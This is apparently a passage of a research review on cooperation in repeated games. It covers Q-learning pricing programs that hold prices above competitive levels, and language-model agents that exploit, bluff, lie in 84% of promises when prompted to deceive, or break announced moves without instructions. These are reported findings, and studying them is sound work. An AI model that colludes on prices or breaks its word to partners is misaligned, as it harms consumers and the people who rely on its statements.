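| 0.50 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.90 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

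People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Making the programs explore much more had mixed effects. At δ = 0.95, it raised their cooperation rate slightly above people's when R was 40 or 48, but cut it from 38% to about 8% when R was 32.

People and programs also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with the highest δ and R, tit-for-tat, grim and their more patient variants accounted for 83 to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The programs almost never learned grim. When R was 48 and δ was 0.95, 64% of the programs learned a rule that cooperates only after mutual defection, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Another 10% learned win-stay, lose-shift, and 6% learned tit-for-tat.

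Two win-shift, lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. Bertrand and colleagues' players follow the same rule in step three, on their way to steady cooperation. Many of Kasberger and colleagues' programs apparently got no further than this rule. It isn't a best response to itself. With R = 48, a player that always defects against it averages 37.5 a round, while a copy of the rule averages 36.5. With more exploration, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common rule in these four games.

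### Simulated sellers and the forced price cut

Economists have mostly used Q-learning to study collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two simulated sellers choose repeatedly from 15 prices. Each seller's program observed both prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows. Prices settled well above the competitive level, where neither seller gains by changing its price for a single period.

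Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program lowered its own price in response, and within a few periods both returned to the high price. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperating.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut lost money in 92% of pairs once the rival's response was included.

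But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to *raise* its price, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered. They explain the recovery by tracing where prices went from each of the 225 possible combinations of last prices. In 914 pairs, every combination led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance.

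This makes the return to high prices weak evidence for punishment, but it doesn't rule punishment out. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every possible outcome, and their punishment is effective if δ is high enough.

A more direct test is whether any deviation raises profit, including one lasting many periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each program's rule fixed and calculated the best response to it. That response earned 17.5% more on average than following the existing rule, and in all but one pair at least one seller could gain by deviating. For five pairs that trained until their rules stopped changing, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4%. A real competitor wouldn't have the other program's table and would have to find the profitable deviation by trial and error. Still, the programs kept prices high largely because they never tried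 the profitable deviations.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how economists distinguish "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. By this standard, the 1,024 pairs are a mixture, since most deterred a one-period cut but not the best longer plan. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that one study of Q-learning sellers found no collusion when the programs explored enough, which also suggests that incomplete learning matters.

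Simulations with a newer learning algorithm give stronger evidence of punishment, though not in most runs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, which can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the rest, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. However, most of the Q-learning pairs also passed a one-period test, and longer deviations against them were still profitable.

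### Training time and unfamiliar partners

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) concludes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair of programs for two million periods, which would take almost four years at one price change a minute. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training only when neither program had changed its rule for 100 million rounds, or about 190 years at the same pace. Frick's programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, which is about five weeks at one change a minute but more than five years at one an hour.

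A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first. But the program would then meet competitors it hadn't trained with, and learned cooperation mostly fails against them. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and switched learning off, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. In a similar earlier test, Calvano and colleagues left learning on. Extra profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

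Changing partners during training didn't solve the problem either. Kasberger and colleagues put programs in groups of ten and gave them new partners after each game, as experimenters do with people. Cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim became the main cooperative rule.

The simulations show that a conditional rule can arise without anyone writing it, but not that this happens at a realistic speed or that the rule works with an unfamiliar agent. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* points out that Q-learning converges in its setting to a rule that punishes a deviation for one period, which a firm could more easily program directly.

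### Learning that anticipates the other agent's learning

An ordinary learner treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed, even though that agent is learning in response. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which takes the other agent's next learning step into account. A LOLA agent looks for changes to its own rule that will benefit it once the other agent has adjusted. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners kept defecting, while LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that this result surprised the researchers.

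LOLA needs information that a competitor would rarely share. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that LOLA assumes knowledge of the other agent's learning rule and considers only immediate effects on that agent's learning. It is also impractical for language models, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

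Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would expect on average in that situation. Advantage Alignment adds a term to the usual training update: the product of the agent's own recent advantages and the other agent's present one. If the agent has done well lately, training reinforces moves that help the other agent, and if it has done badly, moves that hurt the other agent.

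With ordinary reinforcement learning, every language model that Piche and colleagues trained became greedy in all three of their test games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Advantage Alignment, the models cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. Piche and colleagues then stopped training one of these models and trained an ordinary learner against it. The learner failed to exploit the model and moved towards cooperation. Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's payoffs during training but not afterwards.

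In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning by varying their partners. The agents were neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game, so they could adapt to a partner during the game. Each agent played half of its training games against another learner and half against fixed memory-one strategies drawn at random. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced, and they learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner, or were told the partner's identity at the start, ended up defecting.

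Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. Agents that trained against the random strategies learned to work out a partner's rule and respond to it. A new agent that trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate while taking the larger share. Finally, two extortioners trained against each other, and each pushed the other to cooperate more. Two extortioners with fixed rules hold each other to the payoff from mutual defection, but these two could do better because both were still adapting.

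In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate neural network to serve as an agent's learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own moves, payoffs and observations of the other player to adjust the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained the network over lifetimes of 100 matches. Initially, 40% of the lifetimes were against copies, 40% were against ordinary learners, and the rest were against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Once trained, the network needs no access to the other agent's program, payoffs or learning rule.

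The method had the highest average score in tournaments across five games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and also did best when each method played against itself. Some of the methods it beat could observe their opponents' rules directly. Its opponents were all established research methods, so the tournaments are a limited test of how it would do against an agent from an unfamiliar company.

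## Experiments in which language models choose each move

The learning programs in the previous section learned their rules by playing the game repeatedly. A language model can answer without this practice because its training text includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. When an experimenter describes the payoffs and asks for a move, the answer could come from a stable rule, that published theory, or the wording of the prompt.

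### Five questions, fifty times each

Pal and colleagues questioned five models that companies had released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They put the five questions that define a memory-one strategy to each model fifty times, with the standard payoffs. The table gives the shares of cooperative answers:

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known rule |
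|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| Gemini | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects after the other player exploits it and cooperates in every other situation. All five models always continued mutual cooperation, so, apart from Gemini's hesitant opening, they differed only in how they responded to a defection.

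### Equilibria that depend on an endless game

All five strategies are Nash equilibria if the game never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's remain equilibria when the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round.

Claude's rule fails for the same reason as win-stay, lose-shift. Both return to cooperation after mutual defection, so δ must again be at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1 at the standard payoffs. An endless game just meets this threshold, but at δ = 0.99 a permanent defector averages 3.01 a round, slightly more than a cooperator. GPT-5's rule has the same weakness because it differs from Claude's only after GPT-5 has exploited the other player, which can't happen against an opponent that always defects.

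Gemini's rule fails because two copies of it often start with a defection and then take time to recover. At δ = 0.99, they average 2.96 each, while Claude's rule averages 2.98 against Gemini's, so a player would gain by switching to Claude's rule. A player would not gain by always defecting, which averages only about 2.2 against Gemini's rule. In an endless game, a bad start has no effect on the average.

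GPT-4o's rule is grim trigger, which can sustain cooperation with a δ as low as 1/2. Llama's rule forgives 26% of defections that follow mutual cooperation, which is below the limit of about 33% for generous tit-for-tat at the experiment's δ. It limits a permanent defector's payoff to about 2.7 per round.

The failures at a 1% stopping chance are small. Only 2% of the million random memory-one opponents that Pal and colleagues drew earned more against Claude's rule than a copy of the rule would. The weakness becomes serious in shorter games. At a 50% stopping chance, an opponent that always defects averages 3.67 a round against Claude's rule.

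### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

A model that responds correctly to the game's incentives should forgive less as the chance that the game will stop rises. Pal and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the chance as 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

Claude's answers were the same at all four values. Llama switched from a generous rule to grim as soon as the prompt included a stopping chance, then hardly changed as the chance rose. Its strategy was an equilibrium even at 50%, which is exactly grim's threshold. However, Llama's answers contained no evidence that it had calculated this.

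GPT-5 and Gemini adjusted in the expected direction. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 answers at a 1% stopping chance and in 9 at 50%. Gemini opened with cooperation less and less often. Yet neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four values. GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate after mutual defection went up and down without a clear pattern. (The paper prints two conflicting sets of counts for Gemini and GPT-4o, but both sets support these descriptions.)

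In another set of experiments, Pal and colleagues varied x, the amount a player gives up by cooperating, across every whole number from 0 to 10. Each player received 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. A player who defected alone received 10 + x, and one who cooperated alone received 0. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini went from opening with cooperation 46 times in 50 to 5 times in 50. GPT-5 went from choosing cooperation after mutual defection in 49 of 50 answers to 24 of 50.

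Claude kept to Forgiver up to x = 9. The threshold for that rule is now x/(10 − x), so no δ can sustain it once x is above 5. At x = 9, an agent that always defected would average 14 a round against Claude's rule, while Claude would average 4.5. Llama's forgiveness after being exploited varied erratically. At x = 10, mutual defection yields as much as mutual cooperation, so there is nothing to gain by cooperating, but Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all fifty answers.

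Pal and colleagues also entered the five inferred strategies in 15 small tournaments, one for each version of the experiment without a cooperative or competitive instruction. Claude's strategy won 12 of them, but none of the other models' strategies always defected, and an opponent that did would have exposed its weakness.

### A known last round

The models then played each other for ten rounds, with the whole history in the prompt. Each model played one game against every other model and one against a copy of itself. When the prompt described the game as lasting at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When the prompt gave the length as exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in round ten of all its games, and the other four models still cooperated to the end. GPT-5 therefore earned 32 points against each of the others, and each of them earned 27.

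Defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a model can choose it without predicting its opponent's move. Claude and GPT-4o always defected when a prompt described a single round, but they did not always defect in the tenth and last round of a longer game. GPT-5 defected in the last round, which is the first step of backward induction, but did not extend the reasoning to earlier rounds.

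No player defected before the last round, so these games can't confirm the rules in the table. The only evidence of how the models respond to defection is still their answers to hypothetical questions.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues next added a single sentence of instruction to the original prompt. The payoffs stayed the same, but the strategies changed more than they had with any change to the stopping chance:

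| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Almost always defect | Grim |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Mostly defect | Mostly defect | Near win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Near always cooperate | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver |
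| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Near Forgiver |

Telling a model to outscore the other agent gives it a new goal, and always defecting achieves it, since no opponent can finish ahead of a permanent defector. Telling a model to maximise points adds almost nothing, because the original prompt already described the final reward as the total number of points. Yet Claude went from nearly always cooperating to never cooperating when given this instruction.

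The change also reduced Claude's points, although the instruction was to maximise them. Claude's average payoffs per round against the five strategies added up to 14.98 with the original prompt and 6.78 with the instruction. Llama, which kept cooperating with cooperators, reached 8.97 with the same instruction. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o apparently treated defecting as the way to maximise points, which is correct for one round but not for a long game against these opponents.

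### Older models

Earlier experiments found different behavior in older models. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games of known length, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest.

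Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, and its behaviour stayed the same under most changes to the labels, the order of the options and the units of payment. But the opponent never retaliated, so defecting was also the best response. GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving. When told exactly what the opponent would do, GPT-4 defected from the start, but when told only that the other player could make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the opponent's defection. Either a grudge or a calculation could explain the original result, but the effect of mentioning mistakes suggests that GPT-4's response was not purely a calculation.

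GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round. Pal and colleagues report that it also defected in every round when the prompt gave any chance of the game stopping, however small. GPT-4o kept cooperating in the same situation, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In half of the experiment, GPT-4 had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with this version, although participants' scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ significantly between the two versions.

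In *Nicer than humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) tested three older models against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. In Pal and colleagues' account, Llama 3 behaved much like grim, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated, even when the opponent cooperated less than 30% of the time. In one case, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally halfway through a 100-round game against an opponent that always defected. Retaliation can't influence an opponent that moves at random, so the best response is to defect in every round. The test can show that a model is too generous, but not whether it can build cooperation with a partner that responds to its moves.

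These generations show no steady trend. Llama 2 was too generous and Llama 3 was unforgiving. Llama 3.3 forgave either a quarter of defections or none, depending on whether the prompt stated the chance of the game ending.

### Small models over many matches

People who play many matches of known length often learn to defect earlier in each new match, so cooperation breaks down from the last round backward. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for the same pattern in five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each group had five agents using the same model. Every pair in a group played a ten-round match, and then the whole group started again with an anonymous record of all earlier matches.

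The models did not clearly show the unravelling pattern. People typically cooperate for a while and then defect for good, so the round of the first defection is a good measure of unravelling. The models often defected early or switched back and forth, and an early first defection did not necessarily mean that cooperation had ended. Cooperation between these models could therefore be fragile even without backward induction.

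In a separate test, each model played 30 rounds against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Jung and colleagues took the strategies from the earlier experiment with people, who cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs. These are the gaps for the models:

| Model | Cooperation with generous minus extortionate programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 points |
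| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 points |

Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which is the opposite of a conditional strategy. Jung and colleagues call this behavior passive compliance.

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one game, it wrote p for the chance that the other player would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more, so it defected. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but Qwen3-8B mistakenly treated p as fixed, when in a repeated game p depends on its own earlier moves.

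Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not lead to the highest total score. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B's gap between generous and extortionate programs rose from 53 to 80 points, and its first defections in the groups came later. The reminder made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B could evidently follow a conditional strategy but did not reliably do so without the reminder. Jung and colleagues attribute short-sighted defection to reasoning models in general. However, GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, kept cooperating after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' neutral experiment. The problem may therefore be specific to small models or to this prompt.

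### People playing with a machine partner

A model's rule also has to work with human partners. *Playing Against the Machine* reports an experiment, run between March and June 2026, in which 234 people played seven repeated games each. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the earlier ones.

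| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every condition. Without chat, it mostly played in line with tit-for-tat and almost never defected first. Cooperation broke down in 64% of those games, and the human player defected first in nearly all of them. About 40% of participants seemed to follow a strategy of always defecting.

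This mistake lost the participants many points. Against tit-for-tat, someone who always defects can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, or 105 in total, while steady cooperation would earn 150. But the participants could not know that they faced tit-for-tat without testing for it.

With chat, people could learn GPT-5.2's rule before the first move. GPT-5.2 announced a rule in 98% of its pre-game messages, and in about half of them the rule was tit-for-tat. People stated a rule in only 21% of theirs. Permanent defection almost disappeared once chat was available. A second conversation added little, probably because GPT-5.2 had made few defections for people to discuss. The experiment can't separate the effect of the announced rule from the effect of talking at all. The conditions without chat and with a human partner also took place at a different university from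 the other two, although the researchers expected this to make no difference.

People cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but the difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 percentage points in the last three games. Their strategies seemed to differ more. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% of people played tit-for-tat with a human partner and none did with GPT-5.2, while the estimated share who cooperated unconditionally was 15% with a human and 40% with GPT-5.2. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies call for different moves only after a defection, and 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 in this condition followed one.

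*Playing Against the Machine* also reports that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The finding about threats is mainly about GPT-5.2. In the condition that supplied the data, people made only about 14 of the 558 threats, so at least 94 of the 108 that the researchers could check came from the model. GPT-5.2 often threatened to punish a defection and then cooperated anyway. Some of these cases may be forgiveness rather than bluffing, because the two players had talked again before the next move. In either case, a partner that tested the threats could learn that GPT-5.2 was more lenient than it had announced.

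### What a model's next move reveals

With a fixed prompt, the models answer consistently enough for their behavior to be described as a rule. Pal and colleagues asked Claude each of their five original questions fifty times, and Claude's answer to each question never changed. But they had chosen settings that make answers as repeatable as possible. The repetition therefore measures how much answers vary by chance under those settings. It does not test whether the rule would hold with a different prompt.

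In one experiment, Pal and colleagues described the same outcomes as having happened in the first round and asked for a move in the second. Gemini's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 42% to 8%, while Llama's rose from 56% to 100%. The researchers had not told either model to compete or be fair.

The models probably learned part of this behaviour from published game theory. The standard payoffs appear throughout the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can recognise the game even when the moves are renamed L and R. Unusual payoffs are a better test of whether a model can work out a suitable rule for itself. At high costs, Claude's answers stayed the same and Llama's were erratic, which suggests that neither model worked out such a rule. GPT-5 adjusted its answers gradually, which is harder to explain as the repetition of a familiar strategy.

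Giving a model more than one round of history can also reveal behaviour that a memory-one strategy leaves out. When the prompt said only that the other player had just exploited GPT-5, GPT-5 never cooperated. When the prompt added that GPT-5 had exploited the other player one round earlier, it cooperated in 46 of 50 answers, accepting the retaliation much as contrite tit-for-tat does. Claude never cooperated in that situation.

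The largest changes occurred because the models followed their prompts, so the results from neutral prompts don't reliably predict how a working agent will behave. A travel company, for example, would probably ask its assistant to get the best result for the customer, which is closer to "Maximize your own number of points" than to no instruction. The company would need to test the assistant with its actual instructions, and with histories in which the other agent has already defected.

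## Experiments with errors, messages and apologies between language models

In Pal and colleagues' games, no model had to recover from a defection. To study recovery, researchers have to introduce one. They can flip moves at random, script a betrayal, or tell the models that one has already happened. Some experiments also let the agents send messages, so an agent can explain a defection or propose a fresh start.

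Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not affect anyone's payoffs and it is not binding. Such a message should have no effect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent benefits from the other's cooperation whatever it plans to do itself, and so would promise to cooperate either way. In the repeated game, a message can help two agents reach the cooperative equilibrium, because both prefer it to permanent defection.

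### Messages when no move goes wrong

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models play ten rounds with the standard payoffs and no errors. In half of the games, each agent sent one sentence before every move. Average cooperation rose from 59% to 82%, but the gain varied widely between models:

| Model | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
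|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% |

The two large gains came mostly from agents no longer switching moves after every round. Without messages, 80% of the Qwen agents and 86% of the Granite agents did this. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce this pattern. They also replayed Qwen's decisions from this game and three others with different text in place of the message. The partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. Four unrelated sentences, about the colour of the sky and similar facts, reduced it by 7 points, but the same sentences increased switching when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. Part of the benefit for Qwen therefore probably did not depend on what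 the other agent promised.

Messages had less regular effects in *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Each agent was given a cooperative or a selfish personality. Messages changed the level of cooperation in most games, but not in a predictable direction. They tended to lower it when a selfish agent took part. In another version, the agents could exchange only ten numbers with no agreed meaning. They often reused numbers from the payoff table, and their partners' moves varied with the numbers they received. Two sellers' programs might therefore still influence each other even if they were barred from exchanging words.

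Messages work best where nobody gains by breaking a promise. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% among four different models playing a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too.

### Thirty rounds with a 10% error rate

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) combined messages with errors in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. All agents ran on Gemma 3 12B. Each game lasted 30 rounds with the standard payoffs, and the researchers flipped each intended move with probability 0.1. They warned the agents in the prompt that either player could occasionally take an unintended action, but did not give the rate. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and the other agent read it before the next round.

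The researchers also used prompts to give each agent a private character. Neutral agents received no instructions beyond those for the game. The researchers told benevolent agents to care equally about both players' payoffs and not to deceive, but to defend their own scores against exploitation. They told deceptive agents to put their own payoffs first and allowed them to mislead the other player. Each pairing of characters played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

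In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6 one of them defected on purpose to test the other's strategy, describing this in its private reasoning as a "calculated risk". One agent then returned to cooperation while the other retaliated, as happens between two tit-for-tat players. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

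In the matching game with messages, two neutral agents also cooperated early on, then both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most of the remaining rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret the message as marking the defections as accidents, but the agent described its defection as a choice. The message probably helped because it proposed a time to restart. An agent that resumes cooperating alone gets 0, so each has reason to wait until the other is ready.

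Across all games, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If two agents decided independently, both would return in the same round less than 1% of the time at the lower rate and about 5% of the time at the higher one. Agents that agree to restart together, as in round 18, don't have to rely on chance to return in the same round.

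Even so, messages did not bring the agents close to full cooperation. Two neutral agents averaged 2.33 points a round, hardly more than the 2.25 predicted for two tit-for-tat players who make errors. Two agents that always tried to cooperate would have averaged 2.89 at this error rate.

The design may have made the agents harsher. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, although every game lasted 30 rounds. At that continuation probability (δ = 0.7), generous tit-for-tat can forgive only about 5% of defections, so unforgiving play suited the game described in the prompt better than the one the agents played. The history also listed each flipped move as one the player "chose", so an agent could not tell from it which of its own defections had been accidents. An agent needs that information to play contrite tit-for-tat.

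The errors were also easier to handle, since all were implementation errors and each flip was independent. Messages might have helped more after perception errors, because the agents could have compared their records. A real fault, such as broken retry code, can recur every round until someone fixes it, which gives a partner less reason to forgive it.

### What the promises were worth

Tirapongprasert and colleagues counted a lie whenever an agent promised to cooperate and then defected, or claimed that a deliberate defection was an accident. The rate of lying was 1.1% for neutral agents, 0% for benevolent ones and 84% for deceptive ones.

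A deceptive agent promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which it defected and 75% of the rounds in which it cooperated, so its promises were almost useless for predicting its move. The researchers measured how much each message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move. A message that fully revealed a choice between two equally likely moves would carry one bit. Neutral and benevolent agents' messages carried about half a bit, and deceptive agents' messages carried 0.02 bits.

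Excuses also deserved little credit. Of the 1,261 defections examined in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, only 25 were accidents. The words in the agents' private reasoning did not help a classifier tell the accidents from the lies. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated them perfectly, although 25 accidents are a small sample. A partner from another company would not have access to the agent's private reasoning or activations.

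Deception did not pay in these games. The table gives the average payoff per round to the agent in each row. (The paper does not label the table as coming from the games with messages, but the numbers fit those results.)

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

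A deceptive agent outscored a neutral partner by 1.69 to 1.55, but it earned less than the other two characters did against every kind of partner. Its partners stopped cooperating, and both sides then defected for most of the game.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate a population with replicator dynamics. Because each pairing had only a small number of games, they resampled the games 2,000 times. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86% of the samples and a population of deceptive agents in 26%. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the samples.

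The researchers describe this as a flow towards benevolent cooperators, but the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages and 28% without. Two benevolent agents playing each other averaged 1.90 points, less than two neutral agents did, so an entirely benevolent population would score lower than an entirely neutral one. Benevolent agents outscored neutral ones by only 0.01 points against neutral partners and 0.06 against benevolent ones. Fifteen games per pairing are too few to show which of the two would win, though the evidence that deceptive agents would lose is stronger.

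### A shared good helps the deceiver

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the opposite in a public goods game, in which four agents share a supply of apples. In each round, an agent either harvests or cleans. The harvesters split the available apples, and the cleaners get none. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it steady. Once the waste passes a threshold, the supply of apples shrinks, eventually to zero.

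The researchers put one deceptive agent among three benevolent or three neutral ones. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

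Messages increased the group's total, but the deceptive agent gained more than the group did, so the other agents' combined total fell. The deceptive agent's lead over each of the others became about three and a half times as large.

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent pledged to clean. The other three agents cleaned in 62 to 63% of rounds without messages and in 71 to 78% with them. Three agents that clean 63% of the time provide an average of 1.9 cleaners a round, just short of the two needed. At 71% they provide 2.1, so they could keep the apples growing without the deceptive agent's help.

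In a pair, an exploited agent can defect, which denies its partner the benefit of its cooperation. In the group, it can't withhold apples from the deceiver alone. If it stops cleaning, it reduces the supply for everyone, including itself and the others who clean. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also think that a public channel lets a liar escape blame, since nobody in particular has to challenge the lie. But the prompt listed every agent's past moves by name, so the others had the evidence, even though they had no way to punish only the liar.

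The travel assistants' web service has the same structure once more than two companies use it. If three assistants pace their requests, the service runs faster for the fourth too, and the three can't slow it down for the fourth alone.

Messages did little to help honest agents here. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 1.86 a round without messages and 0.79 with them. In the two groups that mixed neutral and benevolent agents, messages slightly lowered the total payoff, because the agents cleaned more than necessary and left apples unharvested.

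### Models that break their word without instructions to deceive

The deceptive agents' prompts permitted deception, so we can't infer from their broken promises how often models would lie on their own. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick without such prompts. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then made its actual move. The prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

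The share of announcements that models broke ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. Where the share was highest, more than 90% of the deviations were already in the private plan.

An agent that breaks its announcement may still be cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents and groups of Llama agents broke about 97 to 98% of their announcements in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each.

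Llama did poorly when grouped with other models. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

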